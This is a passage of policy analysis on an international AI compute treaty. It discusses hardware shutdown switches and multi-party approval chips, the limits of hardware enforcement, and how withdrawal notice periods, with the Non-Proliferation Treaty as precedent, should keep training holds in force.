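Technology might eventually make defiance harder. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's large clusters. They also suggest a version of the chips described earlier that would need continuing approval from several parties. These chips seem less dangerous than the switches, because no single country could turn off another's AI industry during an unrelated quarrel. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that hardware enforcement doesn't yet work well enough for governments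 to rely on.

A state could also avoid a hold by leaving the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea suspended its first withdrawal in June 1993, a day before that period ended. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. A treaty with hold points should at least keep existing holds in force during the notice period. Otherwise a government could announce its withdrawal and let the developer resume training the same day.
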